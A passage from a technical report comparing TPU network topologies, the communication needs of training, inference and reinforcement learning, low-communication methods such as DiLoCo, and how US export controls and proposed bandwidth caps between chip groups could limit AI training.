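8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops.

Much training traffic doesn't have to travel that far. A ring all-reduce uses only links between neighbours, which can all work at full speed however long the ring is. In an all-to-all, each message uses capacity on every link it crosses. Each Ironwood link carries 100 GB/s in each direction, so a chip can send 200 GB/s through its two links along any ring.

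In a ring of four, messages travel one hop on average, including those whose destination is at the same position in the ring, so each chip can send up to 200 GB/s of its own data. In a ring of 16, the average is four hops. Three-quarters of the traffic on each link is then data forwarded for other chips, so each chip can send only 50 GB/s of its own.

By this estimate, an all-to-all gets up to 200 GB/s per chip in a 64-chip cube but only 50 GB/s in the 1,024-chip slice. The higher figure is within the 117 to 235 GB/s that Xu and colleagues estimated for DeepSeek-V3's experts, while the lower is no more than the network card in a B200 server provides. Ibarra and colleagues write that a TPU pod offers bandwidth comparable to NVLink throughout. That is true of traffic between neighbours. They also write that a pod's size allows experts to spread more widely than an NVL72 rack does. A pod does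 have enough chips for this, but one expert group spread over a thousand of them would lose most of the bandwidth that makes wide groups attractive.

Longer paths also add delay, but a network with more hops isn't always slower. Ibarra and colleagues report that for small messages between experts, a TPU torus often has lower latency than NVIDIA's switched design, even though the switched design needs only one hop.

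### Separate chips for training and serving

In April 2026 Google announced two eighth-generation chips, TPU 8t for large-scale pretraining and TPU 8i for serving and post-training, including reinforcement learning. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat writes that Google had anticipated growing demand for inference several years earlier and later decided that customers would benefit from specialised chips.

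| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Layout within a pod | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Chips per pod | 9,600 | Up to 1,152 |
| Bandwidth per chip inside the pod | 1,200 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s |
| Peak four-bit operations per second | 12.6 quadrillion | 10.1 quadrillion |
| Memory per chip | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |

Ironwood has 600 GB/s of one-way bandwidth inside the pod, and Google says it doubled that for both chips. Vahdat also describes 8t as having more scale-up bandwidth, which may refer to the whole pod. Google evidently didn't build slower links for serving, even when it designed a chip and a network specifically for it.

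Training has its biggest advantage outside the pod. An Ironwood chip gets 12.5 GB/s on the data-centre network, a 48th of its bandwidth inside the pod. For 8t, Google built a separate network called Virgo, with up to four times as much bandwidth per chip. Virgo can connect more than 134,000 chips, or about 14 full pods, and Gupta and Mugazambi say Google's software can extend a training job to more than a million chips. Google based Virgo's bandwidth on the needs of training models with trillions of parameters. This investment fits the earlier traffic estimates, since only training replicas have to synchronise.

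Google gave priority to low latency in its serving chip, the 8i. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) quotes Vahdat saying that Google's usual layout "didn't support latency, it supported throughput". The 8i has a new layout and a dedicated circuit that combines partial results from different processors. Google says the circuit cuts the on-chip delay of such operations by up to a factor of five. That would help most in decode, because decode involves a long series of small exchanges.

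The chips also differ in ways unrelated to the network. 8i has about 1.6 times as much memory bandwidth per unit of compute as 8t, which suits decode. Google claims that 8i delivers up to 80 percent more performance per dollar than Ironwood on large MoE models at low latency, but that figure combines the effects of the memory, processor and network.

### The Boardfly layout

Boardfly keeps the direct links between chips but arranges them in three tiers.

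1. Four chips share a board, which has 16 links to the outside.
2. Eight boards form a group of 32 chips. Copper cables join every board to the other seven and take up 11 of each board's 16 links, so some pairs of boards have more than one link.
3. Each board has five links left, which makes 40 for the group. Optical circuit switches use 35 of them to connect the group directly to every other group in a pod of 36.

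That makes 4 × 8 × 36 = 1,152 chips. Gupta and Mugazambi give this total but also mention "up to 1,024 active chips", which is 32 groups. The other four groups may be spares.

Krause (2026), in *Shiftfly*, derives a longest path of seven hops. A message may need one hop to reach the right chip on its own board, one over copper to another board in the group, and one to the chip on that board with the right optical link. It then crosses to the other group in one hop and may need three more to reach its destination. The derivation assumes that every chip on a board links directly to the other three. Gupta and Mugazambi describe the board in one place as fully connected and in another as a ring, in which opposite chips would be two hops apart, but they also give seven hops as the pod's maximum.

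The saving matters more when users need tokens faster. If each hop takes half a microsecond, the longest path takes 8 microseconds in the 1,024-chip torus and 3.5 in Boardfly. DeepSeek-V3 needs 116 exchanges between experts for each token, so the difference could add up to about half a millisecond per token. That is 5 percent of the time per token at 100 tokens per second and 26 percent at 500. Saving 4.5 microseconds would hardly matter in a training exchange that takes a millisecond.

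Google's comparison of 16 hops with seven applies to a group of 1,024 chips, and the same counting methods give different results for smaller groups. Google's slices of fewer than 64 chips lack the links that close the rings, so the table counts the 32-chip slice as a plain grid.

| Chips used | Shape of the torus slice | Longest path in the torus | Longest path in Boardfly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 × 4 × 4 | 7 | 3 |
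| 64 | 4 × 4 × 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 256 | 4 × 8 × 8 | 10 | 7 |
| 1,024 | 8 × 8 × 16 | 16 | 7 |

Boardfly more than halves the longest path between 32 chips, the size of the largest decode groups in SemiAnalysis's tests of NVIDIA racks, if all 32 are in the same Boardfly group. At 64 chips it has no advantage in hops, and the gain becomes large again only for jobs that span hundreds of chips. Google may expect to serve some models across that many chips, and Gupta and Mugazambi describe reasoning and MoE models in which any chip may need to reach any other. But short paths across the whole pod would also help an operator that used small groups, because it could place each copy of a model on any free boards.

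A simulation in *Coco* (2026), a study of an AI assistant for chip designers, supports the case for Boardfly when experts are spread widely. With the same batch size and division of the model, changing from a torus to Boardfly shifted the bottleneck from the network to computation. *MoX* (2026) found that the links can share the load unevenly. It used traffic from a DeepSeek model to project how one with about 4,000 experts would behave on about 1,000 TPUs. When every message took the shortest path, cables between groups became the bottleneck. Sending some traffic by other routes reduced the load on the busiest cable by up to 47 percent with training batches and 42 percent with inference batches, so low hop counts don't guarantee that an all-to-all will run at the full speed of the links.

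The design that keeps Boardfly's paths short also limits its size, because every group needs a direct link to every other. Krause calculates that a machine of 400,000 chips would need 12,499 optical links per group, but only 40 are available. Another tier would solve this but add four hops. A torus is easier to enlarge because each chip needs only six links at any size, and it suits training jobs whose heaviest exchanges are between neighbouring chips.

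### What the choice of hardware implies

Google's training and inference product lines overlap. Vahdat says that both chips can run various workloads. According to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the optical switches can divide an 8t pod into slices of any size or shape, so an operator could use it for many small serving jobs. Google also rents out NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks on the Virgo network, which gives customers a general-purpose alternative to its specialised machines.

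In November 2026 Google added TPU 8tx, which uses the training chip's silicon in a Boardfly network. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* lists its purposes as confidential inference and small-scale training. The same processor can therefore be used in a torus for the largest training runs or in a Boardfly network for serving, and Google also considers Boardfly suitable for some training. The two kinds of system differ more clearly in the network between pods than in the chip.

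Nobody outside Google can yet test how much the specialised layouts help. In mid-November Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon", and Ironwood was the newest generally available TPU. Sales figures for 8i won't show how customers use its network, because a pod of 1,152 chips could run one copy of a model across all of them or 288 copies on four chips each.

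## Training methods that need less communication

The network needs of training and inference can also become more similar if training needs less communication. Conventional training combines gradients across all the replicas after every batch. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time on inference, which doesn't need that exchange, and a family of methods called DiLoCo makes the exchange far less often.

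### How a reinforcement-learning run works

Developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining, mainly to improve skills such as reasoning and coding. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) describes the parts of a typical run. A generator, which is ordinary serving software on its own chips, produces several attempts at each problem. An environment scores them, for example by running the model's code against tests. A trainer then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely and sends the new weights to the generator.

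The most common open method compares each attempt's score with the average for all attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts. Four pass the tests and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 attempts pass, every score equals the average and the problem provides no training signal.

Much of what the generator produces therefore goes to waste. In one run by Chen and colleagues, the model solved 55 percent of the problems on every attempt. In another, the system started more attempts than it needed, to avoid waiting for the slowest, and threw away 60 percent of them.

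Estimates of generation's share of the work in the reinforcement-learning stage range from about half to four-fifths. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, 2026) reports that generation took 49 percent of each step when training a 32-billion-parameter model on 16 chips, or 58 percent with longer reasoning. *SortedRL* (2026) puts the share at up to 70 percent of the computing when answers can run to 16,000 tokens, and *BatchGen* (2026) puts it at 60 to 80 percent of training time. These figures cover only that stage, so they don't show how much of a model's total training is inference.

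The four runs by Chen and colleagues show how developers divide the chips.

| Model | Chips training | Chips generating | Chips per generating copy | Time the trainer spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 64 | 192 | 8 | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 32 | 64 | 8 | 60% |
| Qwen3-235B, third run | 32, later 48 | 24 | 4 | 30–60% |
| GLM-5 | 128 | 128 | 64 | 74% |

The trainer had fewer chips than the generator in only two of the four runs, but generation was the bottleneck in all of them. The obvious remedy would have been to add more chips for generation, and those chips need the kind of network a serving system uses.

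The generators' layouts resemble those of the serving systems described earlier. Each copy of Qwen3-235B fitted in one server. Each copy of GLM-5 used 32 chips for prefill and 32 for decode, and spread its experts over all 32 in both cases. The trainer in this run spread its experts over only eight chips.

The trainer still needed a fast network between servers. It used fully sharded data parallelism, in which each chip stores a slice of the model and gathers the rest of each layer's weights from the other chips when needed. All 128 training chips therefore exchanged weights and gradients throughout each step, while the two GLM-5 copies on the generating side had no gradients to exchange.

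Developers disagree about whether this kind of inference needs low latency. Prime Intellect, which develops open reinforcement-learning software, prioritizes throughput in *RL at 1T Scale* and recommends expert groups that often span 32 or more chips. DeepSeek, as noted earlier, counts the same work among the most sensitive to latency.

The main limit on generation speed can change during a batch. In a typical setup in *BatchGen*, 16 chips begin with 16 attempts each, so throughput matters most at first. But some attempts run much longer than others. The last eight or fewer, each over 40,000 tokens long, took 30 to 80 percent of the generation time. By then there was at most one attempt for every two chips, and the run could finish sooner only if the chips generated each remaining attempt's tokens faster.

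### Sending new weights to the generators

The text of the attempts takes up little space. In the first Qwen3-235B run, a batch had 512 attempts of up to about 32,000 tokens each. At four bytes per token, that is at most about 67 MB.

The weights are thousands of times larger, and the trainer sends them after every update. Prime Intellect's *GLM-5.2 RL weight transfer in 4 seconds using NIXL and ModelExpress* (2026) describes a transfer of 1.6 TB from 64 training chips to 32 generating chips. If the weights divide evenly, each generating chip receives 50 GB, which takes at least one second through a 50 GB/s network card.

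The company's earlier software took 86.1 seconds because it gathered each layer on one chip before broadcasting it. Letting the generating chips read directly from the training chips' memory cut this to 9.3 seconds. Most of the remaining delay came from coordinating a pause across the generating chips. They had been checking whether to pause once every 32 rounds of work, and checking every round cut the total to 3.9 seconds. The transfer was about 2.2 times the ideal 50 GB per chip, partly because some weights don't divide as evenly as the experts do.

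Prime Intellect reports steps of just under five minutes for GLM-5 on 28 servers with 224 chips. If each generating chip received 110 GB every five minutes, it would average nearly 0.4 GB/s. That is about the same as the earlier estimate for gradients in DeepSeek-V3's training, so the amount of data alone doesn't distinguish these transfers from gradient traffic.

The traffic pattern does differ, because weights travel one way, from the trainer to the generators, and the generators don't have to combine anything with one another. The return traffic can be larger than the text alone. For MoE models, the generators often also report which experts they used for each token, so that the trainer can repeat the same choices. Prime Intellect says these reports can reach tens of gigabits per second (a few GB/s) across the whole system in large deployments.

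Generators can also keep working with slightly old weights. Developers have chosen different ways to handle attempts that are unfinished when an update arrives.

- The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate pools of training and generating chips on a shared fast network. Generation stops during the transfer, and the software clears the KV caches so that they never mix results from different weights.
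- *RollArt* (2025) pauses generation, recalculates the caches with the new weights, and then continues the unfinished attempts while the trainer works on the next batch.
- *Olmo 3* (2025) replaces the weights without pausing or clearing the caches. This made training up to four times as fast on the same chips without reducing accuracy.

Chen and colleagues allowed attempts to be up to 16 updates out of date in two of their runs. Very old attempts can destabilise training, which limits how late the weights can arrive. But a generator that gets its weights a minute late can still produce useful attempts, whereas a late gradient stalls every replica in conventional training.

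### Synchronising less often

Pretraining has no separate generation stage, so reducing its traffic between replicas requires a different method. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced one such method, DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), in 2023. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, explains DiLoCo and its successors.

DiLoCo divides the chips into groups called learners. Each learner has a full copy of the model and trains it on different data for H steps, without communicating with the others. The learners then compare their weights with the shared weights they started from and average the changes:

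Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

M is the number of learners, θ_start is the shared starting weights, and θ_m is the weights learner m has reached. Suppose two learners start with a weight of 10, and after H steps one has 8 and the other 9. The changes are 2 and 1, so Δ is 1.5. Simple averaging would make the new shared weight 8.5. DiLoCo instead treats Δ as if it were a gradient and applies momentum, which carries over part of the previous changes. The researchers found that this gives much better models than simple averaging.

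If replicas exchange their changes every H steps instead of every step, the total traffic between them falls by a factor of H. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, each chip sent about 19 GB of gradients and updated weights in each six-second step. If the replicas had exchanged the same amount once every 24 steps, the average would have fallen from about 3 GB/s per chip to 0.13 GB/s.

The chips would still have to send all 19 GB at once. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 successor, avoids this peak by dividing the model into fragments and synchronising them at different times. With 24 fragments, each chip in the example would send about 0.8 GB per step. The learners also keep training during the transfer and apply the result a few steps later.

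Both methods still make every learner wait for the slowest one. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes the exchange as infrequent but still bandwidth-heavy and easily disrupted by delays. Decoupled DiLoCo removes the wait by having each learner send its fragments to a central program, which can update the shared weights after only some of the learners have sent theirs.

Large developers have ordinary engineering reasons to want training that needs less communication. The Google team simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so one fails about every 26 seconds. Conventional training that could drop failed chips and continue spent 58 percent of the time on useful work, compared with 88 percent for eight decoupled learners. Learners can also use different generations of chips or join a run temporarily when spare capacity is available.

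### Traffic saved and models trained

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that training across eight simulated data centres needed 0.84 gigabits per second (Gbps) with the new method, compared with 198 Gbps for conventional training. Synchronising each fragment every 24 steps explains only part of this reduction, which is about 236-fold. Timing probably explains another part, because a conventional exchange must finish quickly to avoid leaving chips idle, while this one can take up to two steps.

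Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbps. Douillard says the run was more than 20 times as fast as it would have been with conventional synchronisation.

Other developers have trained larger models. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pretraining a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1 Gbps network. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet. They call this the largest collaborative training run of its kind in both model size and compute. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight B200 GPUs.

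Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, a method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) that also compresses each exchange. After 30 local steps, a participant sends only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096 parameters and keeps the rest to add to later rounds. Each change sent takes two bits for its value and 12 for its position, so the average is 0.22 bits per parameter instead of 32. Lidin and colleagues report this as 146-fold compression, in addition to the saving from exchanging changes only every 30 steps.

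Each round consisted of 20 minutes of computation and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run that trained a 10-billion-parameter model over the internet, the figure was 82.1 percent, even though the run synchronised only every 100 steps.

Lidin and colleagues report a limit of 500 megabits per second for each "node" in the Covenant-72B run, which is harder to reconcile with these times. Each update is about 2 GB by the compression figures, so downloading 19 of them in 70 seconds takes more than 4 gigabits per second. The two speeds would roughly agree if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight chips, so participants may have needed faster connections than the limit suggests.

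Covenant-72B is still small compared with leading models. At six operations per parameter per token, its pretraining took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, an eightieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Covenant-72B shows that developers can pretrain a useful model this way, but not that the method works equally well for the largest runs.

### Effects on model quality

The Google team made the most direct comparison by training the same models with both methods. A dense model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 percent on text benchmarks with eight decoupled learners and 70.1 percent with conventional training. On image benchmarks, the averages were 58.8 and 58.7 percent. Results were similarly close for dense models of up to 9 billion parameters and for MoE models that used up to 3.8 billion parameters per token. The team also found that DiLoCo compared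 better with conventional training as models grew, which makes the lack of larger tests somewhat less worrying.

Some tests have gone less well. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adjusts the time between exchanges during training and needed 49 exchanges, compared with 65 for DiLoCo. But when eight workers fine-tuned a model, AutoLoCo scored 4.25 percentage points below conventional training on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and DiLoCo scored slightly lower still.

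Covenant-72B's results don't settle the question, because Lidin and colleagues compared the model with others trained on different data. It scored 67.1 percent on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 65.5 for K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained in a single cluster, and 65.6 for Llama 2 70B. It trailed both on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. After fine-tuning, it was 15 points behind K2 on school mathematics but seven points ahead on a harder math test. Lidin and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to data and training recipes, which is plausible but untested.

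### Fast links inside each group

These methods reduce traffic between learners but leave traffic inside each learner unchanged. Each Covenant-72B participant split the model across eight B200s, which exchanged weights and gradients at every step. Each of Google's learners is a smaller conventional training job and can contain several replicas that still synchronise at every step.

In large models, most of the traffic stays inside each replica. By the earlier estimates for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, synchronising the replicas took less than a tenth as much data as the exchanges inside each one. DiLoCo would therefore remove only a small part of the total traffic, but that part has to connect every replica in the cluster.

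Larger models also need larger groups of closely connected chips. Xu and colleagues' minimum of 102 H100s for training Llama 3.1 405B amounts to about 20 bytes of memory per parameter, of which the software can use about 16. At that rate, a 72-billion-parameter model needs eight B200s, which is what each Covenant participant has. A model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would need 112 chips with 288 GB each, more than an NVL72 rack holds. The exact number depends on how precisely the chips store the weights and the optimiser's records. Serving V4-Pro takes as few as four such chips, so training a model of this size needs a much larger closely connected group than serving it does, even with infrequent synchronisation.

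## Controls that limit how AI chips are connected

US export rules once took into account the speed of a chip's links. Researchers have since proposed limiting how many chips can share fast links and how much data can pass between groups of chips. Each control relies on a different assumption about how training and inference use a network.

### The link-speed test of 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for chips that reached thresholds for both computing power and link speed. The bureau measured computing power by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip reached the threshold of 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. The link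 threshold was a total of 600 GB/s across all of a chip's connections to other chips, counting both directions (300 GB/s each way) but excluding connections to its memory.

The bureau wanted to keep China from using advanced computing for weapons design, military planning and surveillance, and it didn't try to distinguish training from inference. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the rules from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the link test reflected an assumption that AI progress depends on networking large numbers of powerful chips.

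The controls applied only to chips that reached both thresholds, so NVIDIA could keep selling to China by slowing the links alone. The A800 and H800 had the same computing power for AI work as the A100 and H100. The A800's links ran at 400 GB/s, compared with 600 for the A100's. CSIS gives 300 GB/s for the H800, but DeepSeek gives 400.

The link test slowed the traffic that training and serving share but hardly affected the traffic that only training has. In the earlier estimates for Llama 3.1 405B, tensor parallelism sends about 240 GB per chip in each six-second training step, which takes half a second on an H100 and 1.2 seconds on an H800. If the chips could do nothing else during the exchange, each step would take about 11 percent longer on the H800. Prefill uses the same exchanges, so its communication would also take more than twice as long. The H800's network cards still ran at 50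 GB/s, far more than the average of 0.4 to 3 GB/s per chip that gradients needed in training DeepSeek-V3 and Llama.

### From link speed to memory bandwidth

The bureau dropped the link test in October 2023. According to CSIS, it did so because manufacturers could understate link speeds or sell chips with adjustable ones, and because developers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The 2022 controls covered chips "programmable to have" the restricted speed, but relied on the speed given in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. The A800 and H800 didn't depend on this loophole, since their links really were slower. DeepSeek showed that such chips could still train a leading model.

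The official text is inconsistent about whether link speed still counted. In a reply to a public comment, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that the bureau retained the link-speed parameter. But the new thresholds, as Export Compliance Daily reported them, used only a computing-power score and performance density, which is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Any data-centre chip with a score of at least 4,800 now needed a licence, including the A800 and H800, however slow its links were. Chips with lower scores also needed one if they had a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

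NVIDIA then designed the H20, with a score of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just under both thresholds. To meet the 2023 rule, NVIDIA cut the chip's computing power and kept its links at the full 900 GB/s, the opposite of what it had done for the 2022 rule.

The H20 caused a dispute because it was well suited to inference. IFP, a US think tank, argued in 2025 that the chip was 20 percent faster than the banned H100 at inference, even though it had about a seventh of the computing power. The figure is plausible for decode, which depends heavily on reading memory, because the H20 reads its memory 19 percent faster than the H100 (4 TB/s compared with 3.35 TB/s). IFP also argued that the rules were written when inference mattered little to developing leading models, and that developers had since come to rely on it for reinforcement learning, for generating training data and for models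 that reason at length.

IFP proposed a threshold for memory bandwidth, or a ban on data-centre chips packaged with types of memory that the US already restricted when sold separately. It also argued that the H20 sales should be stopped under an existing rule, which prohibits exports of such chips for use in a Chinese supercomputer and defines a supercomputer by its total computing power. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s. IFP calculated that about 2,700 would be enough to meet the definition, so the buyers would have needed almost 500 separate data centres to comply. Of the export rules, the supercomputer rule comes closest to limiting group size, but the limit depends on the chips' combined computing power instead of the speed of their links.

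Soon after IFP published its argument, NVIDIA disclosed that the government now required a licence for the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This briefly made link speed a criterion for export controls again, but the government allowed H20 sales to resume within months. In December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA could also sell China the H200 in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20.

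The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January. The bureau now reviews licence applications for chip exports to China case by case if the chip's computing score is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. It applies a presumption of denial to the rest. A B200, with a score of 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, is over both limits.

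| Chip or rule | Computing score | Link speed, both directions | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| October 2022: licence needed if | 4,800 or more, and | 600 GB/s or more | No test |
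| January 2026: case-by-case review if | Below 21,000, and | No limit | Below 6.5 TB/s |

Link speed has only a minor role in the 2026 rule. Exporters must report a chip's interconnect bandwidth, and an independent US laboratory must confirm it by testing samples, but no value disqualifies a chip. The H200's links are 1.5 times as fast as the 2022 threshold. Officials reviewing individual applications could still consider link speed.

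A lower tier of the 2022 rule also had a link test. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* lists this tier's thresholds as 150 GB/s of links or at least 8 trillion operations per second. Any modern AI chip far exceeds 8 trillion operations per second, so the link test makes no practical difference to whether this tier covers it. IFP relied on this tier in 2025 to argue that the supercomputer rule covers the H20.

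### Selling chips in fixed sets

Export rules determine who can buy a chip. In a 2024 paper for the research organisation RAND, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed limiting what the buyer can do with it. Manufacturers would sell chips in small groups called "fixed sets". Chips within a set could communicate at full speed, but the owner couldn't easily network them with chips outside it.

The proposal assumes that useful serving fits inside one set and large-scale training doesn't. A company that bought a thousand sets of eight B200s could run four copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on each set, or 4,000 in all, but it couldn't use the 8,000 chips efficiently for one conventional training run.

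rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* includes fixed sets among the features that could enforce export restrictions by making a chip less useful for prohibited purposes. It suggests phasing in the requirements, since some of the features on its list may take years of research to make secure.

### Capping traffic between groups

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, adapted the fixed set to chips already in data centres. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international agreement to halt or limit AI development. Under such an agreement, a country might need to prove that its chips were serving models, not training new ones.

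One proposal uses network equipment to divide chips into permitted groups. Chips would communicate at full speed within a group but very slowly between groups. A physical switch would set each group's outside connection to a low speed, such as 1 megabit per second, or a normal one, such as 400 gigabits per second. Inspectors and security cameras could check the switches without seeing any code, weights or data. The parties to an agreement could later change the group size or the speed cap. But a country that abandoned the agreement could quickly restore its network, which would be harder with fixed sets of chips.

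Scher and Thiergart illustrate the cap with Llama 3.1 405B and groups of 128 H100s, the size of Meta's training replicas. At two bytes per gradient, each group would send about 810 GB every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s, which is about 1 GB/s per chip. The earlier estimate was 3 GB/s per chip because Meta sent four-byte gradients and then two-byte weights. Scher and Thiergart chose a low figure for training and a high one for serving to see whether a gap between the two would remain.

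For serving, they assume that only tokens enter or leave a group. Llama has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. Meta reported about 5,000 input tokens per second on 16 chips. Scaling that up to 128 chips gives

40,000 tokens per second × 17 bits = 85 KB/s.

Training would need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. Most of that gap arises because the comparison counts gradients for a whole model in training, but only the short numbers that identify words in inference.

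Developers could narrow the gap with DiLoCo and similar methods, which exchange less data less often. Scher and Thiergart assume exchanges that are 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent. Each group would then send 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. A cap of 1 megabit per second, or 125 KB/s, would make even that training about 100 times slower while leaving enough bandwidth for the 85 KB/s of tokens.

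Serving has become much faster since then. In SemiAnalysis's test of DeepSeek R1, a GB200 rack processed up to 14,125 tokens per second per chip, half of them input and half output. At that rate, 128 chips would need about 1.9 MB/s in each direction, 15 times the suggested cap. Scher and Thiergart expect that operators could compress tokens to less than one bit each, which would bring the traffic back under the cap, to about 113 KB/s. Without that compression, the cap would have to rise, which would make it easier to evade.

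They also considered whether a developer could evade the cap by splitting one very deep model into 128 pipeline stages, with one group running each stage. The groups would then exchange the results for each token instead of gradients. If the model represents a token as 5,000 two-byte numbers, each token takes 10 KB, and the cap allows only 12.5 tokens per second. Even with hundredfold compression, the system would process 1,250 tokens per second, about 1/2,000 of the rate Meta's cluster reached when training Llama.

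A permitted group of chips can still train a model by itself, but 128 H100s would need about 24 years to train Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on up to 16,384 H100s. Larger groups or faster chips would shorten that time.

The cap also creates problems for serving. Models that produce images or video might exceed a limit designed for text, and loading Llama's weights at 125 KB/s would take 75 days. To make loading practical, Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A developer could misuse that window to combine the results of training in different groups. But at 6.2 seconds per step, each group would have completed nearly 28,000 steps since the last exchange, compared with a maximum of 500 in the DiLoCo experiments they cite.

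Hidden connections could also undermine the cap. Researchers have trained a model with a billion parameters over links of 500 megabits per second, about as fast as a 5G phone connection. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of their paper warns that indirect checks like this are difficult to make robust against cheating, especially as distributed training improves.

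### A test on two servers

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a simple version of the mechanism and tested it in July 2026. Scher supervised the project, so it isn't an independent check of the proposal. They used two servers with two A100s each, joined by a single 100-gigabit-per-second Ethernet link, and recorded the traffic between the servers every 15 seconds.

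For training, Sarbakysh and Moskvin fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model. For serving, they ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on one server, along with models that generate images and video. Training traffic averaged about 1 GB/s in one comparison and 2 to 3 GB/s in another, while traffic from serving text averaged about 10 KB/s. They proposed a cap of 1 MB/s between servers, eight times the 125 KB/s that Scher and Thiergart suggested for a much larger group.

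| Case | Permitted group | Training traffic per group | Serving traffic per group | Suggested cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart's estimate for Llama 3.1 405B | 128 chips | 131 GB/s | 85 KB/s | 125 KB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test | 2 chips | 1–3 GB/s | 10 KB/s | 1 MB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate for DeepSeek-R1 | 72 chips | About 100 GB/s | About 1 MB/s | None given |

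The training setup makes the contrast larger than necessary. It split the model's weights across both servers, so the chips had to gather weights over Ethernet throughout each step as well as combine gradients. An 8-billion-parameter model can be trained with a full copy on each server, so that the servers would exchange only gradients.

In the DiLoCo test, each server trained its own copy of Llama 3.1 8B and exchanged results every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB in the conventional run to about 100 GB, but each exchange produced a spike of 150 to 200 MB/s, which triggered an alert set at 1 MB/s. Spreading the traffic evenly wouldn't have prevented the alert. The conventional run would have taken about 80 minutes to send its 10 TB at 2 GB/s, and 100 GB over the same time averages about 20 MB/s, which is still above the alert level.

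The test didn't include compression, which could have made evasion much easier. The participants in Covenant-72B sent an average of 0.22 bits per parameter in each exchange. If the same compression worked as well for an 8-billion-parameter model, each server would have to send only 220 MB per exchange, which takes less than four minutes at 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also set an alert for more than 2 GB in an hour, but that would allow nine such exchanges an hour.

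The cap would be much more effective against large models, because the amount of data to send grows with the number of parameters. Sending one Covenant-72B update of about 2 GB at 1 MB/s would take 33 minutes, longer than the 20 minutes of computation between exchanges. For a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the same compression would leave 44 GB to send, taking about 12 hours. The test is reasonable evidence that a cap can stop ordinary training and basic DiLoCo, but not that it can stop every run with a small model.

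Sarbakysh and Moskvin also estimated the traffic for DeepSeek-R1. In training, a group that sends and receives one set of two-byte gradients (1.34 TB) every 10 seconds moves about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, which they round down to 10¹¹. For serving, they assume that 72 chips each process 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token, which is 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second, or roughly 10⁶. The rounded training figure is 100,000 times the rounded serving figure.

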